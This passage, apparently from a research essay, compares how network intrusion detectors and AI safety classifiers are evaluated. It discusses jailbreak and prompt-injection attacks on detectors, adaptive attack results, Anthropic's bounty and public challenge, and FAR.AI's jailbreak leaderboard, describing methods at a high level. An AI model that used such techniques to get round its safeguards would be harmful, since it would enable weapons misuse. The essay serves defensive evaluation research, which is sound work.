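Sommer and Paxson expected little evasion in practice because most attackers were indiscriminate and evading a detector took expertise, time and effort. An attacker who wants any vulnerable machine has little reason to spend a week getting past one organisation's detector.

For network intrusion, this judgement has held up fairly well. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an outsider normally can't see the detector's output and so can't tell which attempts it flagged. Many published attacks also use gradients, which describe how to change an input to move a model's output in a chosen direction. Calculating them requires knowledge of the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial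 Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an earlier finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection, and describes simple, blind changes to the traffic as more practical. The lack of evidence isn't conclusive, since successful evasion may go unnoticed, and attackers have little need to evade learned detectors if few networks depend on them.

The premise that attackers are indiscriminate is weakest for someone who wants help with a weapon. An attacker in 2010 could choose among millions of machines, but only a few models can give expert help with a difficult biological task. Someone who needs one of those models can't move on to an easier target unless an unguarded open-weight model is good enough. Anthropic wrote in its September threat report that sophisticated and persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards". These actors are much closer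 to the targeted attackers whom Sommer and Paxson treated as the exception.

The premise holds much better for casual misuse. Someone who wants an insulting poem can switch to another model or give up, and most such people probably won't spend hours trying to get past the classifier. A classifier that stops only familiar and clumsy attempts may therefore prevent most casual misuse.

The other premise is that evasion is laborious, which depends partly on how strong the safeguard is. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs from attackers' own machines, and *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers in those cases bypassed guardrails with simple measures. Getting past a strong weapons classifier may take far more work, but a well-funded group has the resources to do it. Such a group may also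 have expertise in language models even if it lacks expertise in biology.

A chat service also makes some of the attacker's work easier by giving feedback. The user of a guarded model usually learns within seconds whether a request failed, whereas an outsider attacking a network may never find out whether the NIDS raised an alert. But failed attempts can also help the developer spot an attacker, because a long series of them under one account looks unusual. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that attackers' probing of machine learning systems generally differs noticeably from ordinary use, so conventional security measures can help to stop it. This protection disappears if the classifier is public, because an attacker can download it and test against it in private.

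Shared jailbreaks undermine both premises. If someone spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the average effort is six minutes per user, and only one of them needed any expertise. Wagner and Soto warned of something similar, that the writers of attack scripts might build evasion into them. The problem may be worse for a chat service than for networks, which differ more in their traffic and configuration. All users of a chat service face the same classifier, so a jailbreak that works for one will usually work for the others.

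Attackers who share a jailbreak risk losing it, because the developer can find it too and train a classifier to block it. Piet and colleagues showed that weekly retraining kept up well with publicly shared jailbreaks. A popular jailbreak may therefore help many casual users for a short time. Someone planning serious harm has good reason to keep theirs secret, so the most dangerous attacks are also the least likely to reach the developer's training data.

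### Altered features and altered text

An attack that fools a detector on paper may be impossible to carry out. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain this by separating the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or network connections, from the feature space, which contains the numbers that a detector calculates from them. If $z$ is a real object and $\varphi$ is the calculation, the detector $g$ judges $\varphi(z)$. A researcher working in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ such that

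$$g(\varphi(z)+\delta) = \text{benign}$$

A real attacker needs another object $z'$ that still does harm and satisfies

$$g(\varphi(z')) = \text{benign}$$

There may be no $z'$ whose features equal $\varphi(z)+\delta$. Suppose a detector measures how long a connection lasts and the average gap between its packets. A researcher can enter a longer duration and a shorter gap, but no real connection with the same number of packets can have both. Some features also describe the target's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. When an attacker changes a real object to alter one feature, other features often change too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these other features side-effect features, and the changes to them may make the attack easier to detect.

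They list four constraints that a real attack must meet:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes.
- The altered object must still do what the attacker wants.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive any filtering or other processing before the detector sees it.

According to elShehaby and Matrawy, most research on evading learned NIDSs changes only the detector's input features, not the network traffic itself. Some of the alarming results may therefore exaggerate the danger. But having to produce a working attack doesn't always protect a detector. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues altered real malicious apps until they evaded a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. This took a few minutes per app on average.

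Most of these obstacles don't apply to text. An attacker who finds wording that the classifier accepts can submit it directly, without having to work backwards from a list of features. Attackers can type almost anything, and it needs to look plausible only if a person reads the conversation. The remaining constraint is that the disguised request must keep its meaning, because the guarded model has to interpret it correctly and answer it well.

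There is some evidence that disguising a request makes the answer worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. This let them measure whether a jailbroken model answered correctly, which is difficult with dangerous questions. They tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks. All eight got past the refusals on mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

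Jailbreaks appear to reduce accuracy less as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models at Anthropic, using five science benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. An automated attack that they had optimised against Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. They advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

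Even a small loss could matter in a long project because losses compound across steps, as in the model of Sharma and colleagues. A 7.7% loss at each of ten independent steps would more than halve the chance of completing all ten. Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses on questions that required more reasoning, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test of one agentic task. Their main benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, so the results may understate the damage to longer work. However, the 2% figure suggests that the best attacks may avoid most of the loss.

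### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of language model defences against adaptive attackers. The researchers, several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some placed a detector before or after the model, and some used a secret signal that an attack would disturb. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

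For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat it. They could use gradients, reinforcement learning or an automated search that revised its attempts based on the results. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automated judge. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

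Four of the defences were detectors. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections showed no obvious sign of harm, so the researchers doubted that the detectors could have caught them without flagging many more benign texts. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

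On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded 100% of the time. The group was credited with a success if any member succeeded. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99%. The result shows that the defences fail against a large group, but it doesn't show how likely a typical participant was to succeed. The group's success may be the more important measure for a jailbreak that people can share.

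These results don't transfer directly to the classifiers that guard against weapons misuse. The search used each detector's confidence score, which outsiders usually can't see, as well as its decision. The researchers also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how much it would cost to break. An attacker with less access and less money might do much worse. Estimates of the cost of breaking a defence come mainly from red-teaming and bug bounties.

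The detectors were also looking for prompt injection, which is arguably harder for a classifier to detect than weapons content. An instruction to move a meeting is harmless if the user wrote it and an attack if a stranger hid it in an email, so the text alone may not be enough to distinguish them. A weapons classifier can look for dangerous subjects, and an output classifier can also check the model's answer. Three of the four detectors were also small models built on BERT. The jailbreak defences that failed in the study relied on a protective prompt or on training the guarded model, rather than on a separate classifier. Weapons classifiers may well be more robust than the four detectors, but attackers found ways past Anthropic's original ones.

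### Attackers with less access

Two papers from June 2026 tested attackers who could see only the outcomes of their attempts. In the *AutoDojo* benchmark (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a prompt injection, learns how often it succeeded and revises it. The attacker gets six rounds, doesn't know which defence is in place and sees no scores. The same injection has to work across different users' requests, as in the worst-case formula above.

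The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the adaptive one. DataFilter is a language model that removes suspicious text. DRIFT restricts an agent's actions to a plan based on the user's request and uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task.

| Defence | Model running the agent | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
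| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| PIGuard | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the static attack was clearly misleading, but 28% is also far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reported. The tests used different models and methods and gave attackers different access, so we can't attribute the gap to access alone. Still, the gap suggests that results for a very strong attacker may be a poor estimate of what a weaker one would achieve.

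A static ASR may also be low even if the defence contributes little. Without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any detector in front of that model would have looked excellent.

Some defences held up well under the adaptive attack, particularly those that track where information came from and limit what an agent may do with it. These defences don't need to recognise an attack from its wording. Detectors did worst when the agent had to learn what to do from outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard in 54.2% of those cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task.

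For a few weak defences, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. An attacker could always use the static attack, so the true worst case must be at least as bad as the static result. Ma and colleagues had required the adaptive method to return something different from its starting examples. An adaptive test measures the best attack that one method found, and a better method could find a stronger one.

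He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared static attacks with six adaptive methods in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each defence, they took the highest success rate any attack achieved. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points, so the average increase across the two models was 15.8 points.

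Part of this increase may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, selected for being vulnerable. The static attacks might also have scored above 21.7% on those 40. He and colleagues were also proposing a new defence, so they had some interest in showing that existing ones fail. Their own defence kept every adaptive attack below 10%, but they tried only six methods.

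Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence. The results of Ma and colleagues suggest that detectors can also reduce the success of an adaptive attacker with a small budget. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. PIGuard prevented nearly half of those successes and ProtectAI about 70%. But both detectors removed so much legitimate content that the agents' success at ordinary tasks, with no attack present, fell by a quarter to a half.

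## What red-teaming can and cannot establish

Developers usually test their safeguards against adaptive attackers by red-teaming. If every red-teamer fails, the developer usually argues that a real attacker would need at least comparable effort, because skilled people tried for a known number of hours. These failures support only a claim about how hard the system is to break, and the strength of that claim depends heavily on who tried and what counted as success.

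### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually detailed public record of such testing. Sharma and colleagues used both examples written to fit a policy and attacks that a language model invented. They gave the model forbidden requests and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, then added the attacks it produced, including some long conversations, to the training data.

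The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier, because it has to decide whether to stop an answer before the answer is complete. Each training answer of $T$ tokens has a single label $y$, harmful or harmless, and the classifier learns to predict that label from every opening stretch of the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\left(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\right)$$

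The terms in the sum penalise the classifier at each token when its predicted probability $p$ is far from the correct label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which the researchers kept to stabilise training. During training, they gradually replaced $p$ with the highest value it had reached so far in the answer. This matches deployment, where harmless text later in an answer can't undo a decision to cut it off.

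Labelling whole answers causes a problem when harmful and harmless ones begin alike. If half the answers with a certain innocent opening go on to give dangerous instructions, the formula rewards a prediction of 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in their later probe by giving each token $t$ a different weight:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

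Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word rarely triggers it, and $\tau$ was 1. A token with a score of 4 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −2, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. Averaging and weighting together worked better than either alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, but this was another static test.

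### The 2025 bounty and the public challenge

In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. A language model compared each answer with a list of points from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, which had to pass on all ten questions.

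The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and they warned that the self-reports might have inflated it. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for specialist work. But the participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could find out which of their answers had passed and then resubmit.

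Simon Willison objected on his weblog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Red-teamers found such jailbreaks, and nine reports passed on more than six questions. Over 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the choice of questions strongly affected how robust the system looked. An attacker can also combine several partial jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues therefore pooled each person's reports and found that the most successful participant matched the unguarded model's level of detail on six questions.

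Many of the partial successes were probably less useful than their scores suggest. The best reports mostly exploited the automated grading, either by asking a more innocent version of the question or by drawing out very long answers that happened to cover many points on the list. One report initially appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable when assessing the classifier, but an assessment of the whole system should count it, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

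The prototype also refused far too much ordinary traffic for real use, so the failed attacks are weak evidence about any version released to users. To address this, Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against other set-ups. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% once an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Improved classifiers that refused much less traffic did better still. But the red-teamers had not targeted the improved version, and they might have found different weaknesses if they had.

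The public challenge involved many more people. The Decoder reported that Anthropic opened a demonstration version to attack from February 3 to 10, 2025, this time with eight questions. The safeguards held for five days. By the end, 339 active participants had made over 300,000 attempts, and four had passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

The bounty's result is quite compatible with this outcome. If one participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, the chance that a group of 183 includes nobody who can is

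$$\left(\frac{338}{339}\right)^{183} \approx 0.58$$

This comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and ran for different lengths of time. Still, a bounty of that size would more often than not miss a jailbreak that a somewhat larger crowd could find within a week.

### Comparing four designs

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported red-teaming four systems. The first was their own version of the 2025 design. The second used a single exchange classifier, which judges the request and answer together. The third and fourth were cascades, and the fourth began with the probe. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack passed on more than five of eight questions, with the threshold for passing again set at half the unguarded model's detail. They divided the count by the number of attempts because some systems received many more attempts than others.

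| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The rate for the exchange classifier is less than half that of the last-generation system, but the counts are small. Suppose the two were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined attempts, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being found in it. The chance that it would have had two or fewer is

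$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about one time in four. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.15 for the final system against the last generation. Pooling the three newer systems gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts and lowers the probability to about 0.045. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, and it is weaker if the decision to pool them was made after seeing the results.

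These calculations also assume that attempts are independent, which they clearly are not. The final system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. At that pace, many must have been small edits of earlier attempts or the output of a script. Others were hardly attacks. In the 2025 replay, even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get them past the classifiers. Successes can also cluster, since a person who finds one weakness may submit several attacks that use it. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the calculated probabilities indicate.

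How the researchers counted attempts may also have affected the rates. They included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. But a stricter classifier pushes more users above 5%, which adds attempts to the denominator and makes the system look more robust. A skilled attacker who was rarely refused would be left out of the denominator.

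In the rounds for the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their grading lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made red-teaming more effective, so the lower rates may understate the improvement. But Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged participants from submitting some attacks that would have counted as high-risk.

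Discovery times are also hard to compare. The four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system took an average of 27 self-reported hours to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. The final system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum time for any system. But that minimum comes from a single discovery, and the fastest of 13 discoveries would tend to be much quicker even if the systems were equally strong.

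The bounty for the two-stage cascade produced no universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside it found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest evidence of what a bounty can miss. The bounty correctly measured what its own participants could do, but these experts could do more. The paper includes no such finding for the final system, but that system received only about a third as many attempts as the cascade.

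### What a count of zero rules out

Statisticians have a shortcut for interpreting a run of failures, called the rule of three. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

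If the calculation uses hours instead of attempts, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out a rate above about one per 580 hours. Fifteen people working full time would put in 580 hours in a week. The bounty of over 1,000 hours that Anthropic cited when it launched Fable 5 rules out only rates above about one per 330 hours.

Even these limits assume that one person's hour is as good as another's, and that hours add up across people. The 183 participants in the 2025 bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of sustained work, as the one against the exchange classifier did, then 183 people who mostly stop much earlier may all miss it, while a determined group that keeps working could find it.

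The rule fits better when a computer draws the attacks at random. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, did this in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team started from 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per domain, tested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran those that passed on all 72.

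| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be chance, and the expert's results confirm it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from the same two developers, also had no universal jailbreaks. The test is much better evidence than any comparison of bounties for how these systems rank against known techniques, because every model faced the same attacks.

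It is harder to say how robust the two best models are. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 attempts implies that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. But there are 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 could still work. The expert's 500 combinations narrow this somewhat. Expert guidance raised the success rate about twelvefold on Grok and more on Gemini. If it also raised the rate twelvefold on Fable 5, zero successes in 500 would suggest that fewer than about 0.05% of random combinations work, or up to about 50,000 in total.

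The combinations also overlap. Each uses one of 23 core strategies to carry the harmful request. If the core strategy mostly determines whether an attack works, the effective sample size is closer to 23 than to 1,000. If we treat those 23 as a random sample of the strategies attackers might use, a clean result rules out only a success rate above about 12% among the other strategies.

Timm and colleagues used the rule of three themselves to calculate the $14,000 figure, and they corrected their cost estimates for near-duplicates. The figure is a lower limit on the average cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would need 333 attempts on average but would have a 26% chance of success within the first 100. The calculation gives the same limit of $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including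 biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the figure mostly reflects the size of the test.

The exact costs for the weaker models depend on the method too. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while a more elaborate formula in the technical report gives $206. Both figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Both methods rank the models in the same order. FAR.AI warns in the announcement that a good result is "not a certificate of safety".

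Grading errors made the test stricter than it looks. Human labellers found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreak attempts and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successes. If those errors were evenly spread, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to record a 75% success rate. The graders therefore probably missed some universal jailbreaks of the weaker models. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros. The labellers also read 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after rechecking disagreements, found no successful jailbreaks.

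The leaderboard counts only successful attacks, so a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score. This matters for Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested in the week of July 13, before Anthropic relaxed its biology blocks. The test covers each system as a whole, so it can't show how much of the result is due to a classifier and how much to the model's own refusals.

The most important gap is that Timm and colleagues excluded any method that revises an attack after seeing the target's response, because such methods require far more resources to run. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore strong evidence about combinations of known techniques but very limited evidence about adaptive attackers, and a larger random sample from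 the same components would not change that.

### Tests by governments and other outsiders

Government testers have had more success than the bounties. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Xander Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested. For some models, the time this took had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. It also varied by subject, with biological misuse taking about five hours and other harmful content ten minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and Davies attributed the longer times to developers' work on safeguards.

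These results support a different kind of robustness claim. "Expert testers broke it in seven hours" gives a measured time for a particular group, while "nobody broke it in 1,736 hours" gives only a lower bound for a group that may be less skilled. The institute's team also works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, so a published time may describe one that no longer exists.

A newer public test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, and has results for 54 models. In November 2026, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing on a single chemical weapons attempt. Gemini 4 Neon's figures were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give an attacker about even odds of at least one success in 50 attempts. One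 success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros for OpenAI's earlier model. They show that a system can have no known universal jailbreak and still fail fairly often in a long series of attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Unlike FAR.AI's score, the index also depends on whether a model answers harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would not score well. But a high score would mainly be evidence that a model resists known attacks.

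Outsiders who could test for more than this face practical obstacles. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that trying to elicit harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections for ordinary security research may not clearly apply. Gleave adds that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixing the problems. Some researchers who find a jailbreak may therefore keep quiet. This makes the lack of a published universal jailbreak weaker evidence than a failed bounty, where participants had permission to attack and a reason to report what they found.

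## How the two fields' remedies differ

Sommer and Paxson ended their critique with recommendations, and other security researchers have since added stricter rules for splitting data and reporting results. AI developers follow some of this advice, but they put much more weight on attacking the finished system.

### Scope, attackers and the cost of errors

Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to start by describing the threat: what kind of network the detector will protect, how much harm a missed attack would do, how skilled the attackers are, and how much evasion matters. Researchers should then pick a narrow task and explain why machine learning suits it. If a detector looks only for computers that guess passwords, for example, an analyst knows roughly what each alert means, but the detector won't find other kinds of attack.

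AI developers have largely done this where the stakes are highest. Their most heavily tested classifiers cover a few kinds of weapon. Sharma and colleagues described the expected attacker as a non-expert who needs detailed answers to a long series of questions. A narrow policy is easier to cover with training examples, and it limits how much ordinary traffic the classifier can disrupt. But it leaves much of the misuse in Anthropic's threat reports, such as fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents, to other safeguards.

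The two fields also limit the effect of false alarms in similar ways. Sommer and Paxson suggested summarising activity over longer periods, so that harmless bursts matter less, and checking an alert against other information before it reaches an analyst. An AI developer that reviews only accounts with repeated flags does much the same. These measures ease the base-rate problem but don't help with attacks that the detector never flags.

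Later security researchers asked for more on evasion than Sommer and Paxson had. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found that more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. They recommend assuming an adaptive attacker and, where possible, letting that attacker see how the detector works. AI developers' bounties involve adaptive attackers, but participants mostly see only the system's responses. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would withstand someone who has stolen it and can test attacks on it in private.

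### Ten common mistakes

Arp and colleagues looked for ten mistakes in the 30 papers, and every paper had at least three. The table gives their remedy for each mistake and the closest practice for safety classifiers.

| Mistake | Remedy | Closest practice for safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Compare several estimates of the real data; avoid mixing incompatible sources | Developers sample their own traffic; many academics combine public datasets |
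| Inaccurate labels | Check false positives or a random sample by hand | Staff check some of the labels that models assign |
| Training on information that wouldn't be available in practice | Set test data aside early and respect time order | Some researchers hold back attack families or later months |
| Dataset shortcuts | Inspect what the detector relies on | Leave-one-dataset-out testing |
| Settings tuned on test data | Tune on separate validation data | Separate calibration sets, sometimes of curated prompts |
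| Weak comparisons | Include simple methods and ones without learning | Comparisons with older classifiers or general models |
| Unsuitable measures | Choose measures that matter in operation | Refusal rates on production traffic |
| Ignoring the base rate | Report precision and recall; relate false alarms to the volume of benign traffic | Flag rates, from which outsiders can't calculate precision |
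| Laboratory tests only | Test in realistic conditions, ideally in deployment | Shadow deployment |
| Inappropriate threat model | Define the attacker and test adaptive attacks | Red-teaming and bounties |

Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and the third mistake in the table affected 73%. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. Of the respondents, 92% agreed that laboratory-only testing is common in security research. Only 46% thought the base-rate mistake was easy to avoid, about two decades after Axelsson published the calculation.

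Some of these remedies, such as tuning a threshold on separate data, need only more care, but others need data that researchers may be unable to get. Arp and colleagues accept that a researcher can often reduce the bias in a sample but not remove it. They recommend stating the limitation, which at least helps readers interpret the score.

### Testing in time order

If researchers split their data at random, a detector can learn from attacks that appeared after the ones it has to catch. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters for malware, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

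- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same time.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they estimated at about 10%.

They applied these rules to two published classifiers, DREBIN and MAMADROID. The table gives F1 scores. In the time-ordered tests, they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years.

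| Test | DREBIN | MAMADROID |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time order, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, time order greatly lowered both scores. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the decline almost disappeared. This is mostly a property of the F1 score. If 90% of the apps are malware, a program that flagged every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives

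$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{0.9 + 1} \approx 0.95$$

DREBIN's 0.94 is no better than that. MAMADROID's original paper had reported its best score, 0.99, from a test with 86% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues also introduced a measure of how well a classifier lasts. If $f(x_k)$ is its score in month $k$ of $N$, the area under time is

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(x_k)+f(x_{k+1})}{2}$$

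This is roughly the average monthly score. Over 24 months, the score was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MAMADROID and 0.64 for a deep learning classifier. The original papers' best scores would have put MAMADROID first. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to a time-ordered malware test is the nine-month test by Piet and colleagues. Without retraining, their detector still caught most jailbreaks at the end. Jailbreak detectors may therefore lose accuracy more slowly than malware detectors, although the dataset may have understated how much jailbreaks changed. FAR.AI's leaderboard is nearly the opposite of a time-ordered test because it mostly uses techniques that were public before the test. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that a classifier should be expected to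 do well on past malware, and the same caution seems right for past jailbreaks.

The rule that a test set should match real-world proportions of attacks is hard to apply to rare misuse. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, a test set with 1,000 attacks would need about 100 million benign exchanges. Researchers can instead calculate precision from the true and false positive rates for several plausible base rates.

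Splitting the data by date keeps a detector from training on samples newer than the ones it is tested on, but it doesn't test the detector against an adaptive attacker. Malware writers in 2015 had no reason to evade a classifier that nobody had deployed against them.

### Sending the experiment to the data

Sommer and Paxson recommended testing on real traffic from several large networks, since a detector that works at one site may depend on patterns specific to that site's traffic. Operators rarely release such traffic, so they suggested mediated access, in which a researcher sends an analysis program to the operator, who runs it on private traffic and returns only the results. But the researcher can't freely read the false alarms to find out what caused them, and the operator has to check that the results don't reveal private information.

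Network researchers also have a partial alternative in flow records. Rimmer and colleagues explain that these records keep a connection's addresses, times, and packet and byte counts but omit its contents, which makes real traffic easier to publish. Chat logs have no good equivalent, because a record of when a user wrote and how many words they used would be almost useless for testing a classifier that judges text.

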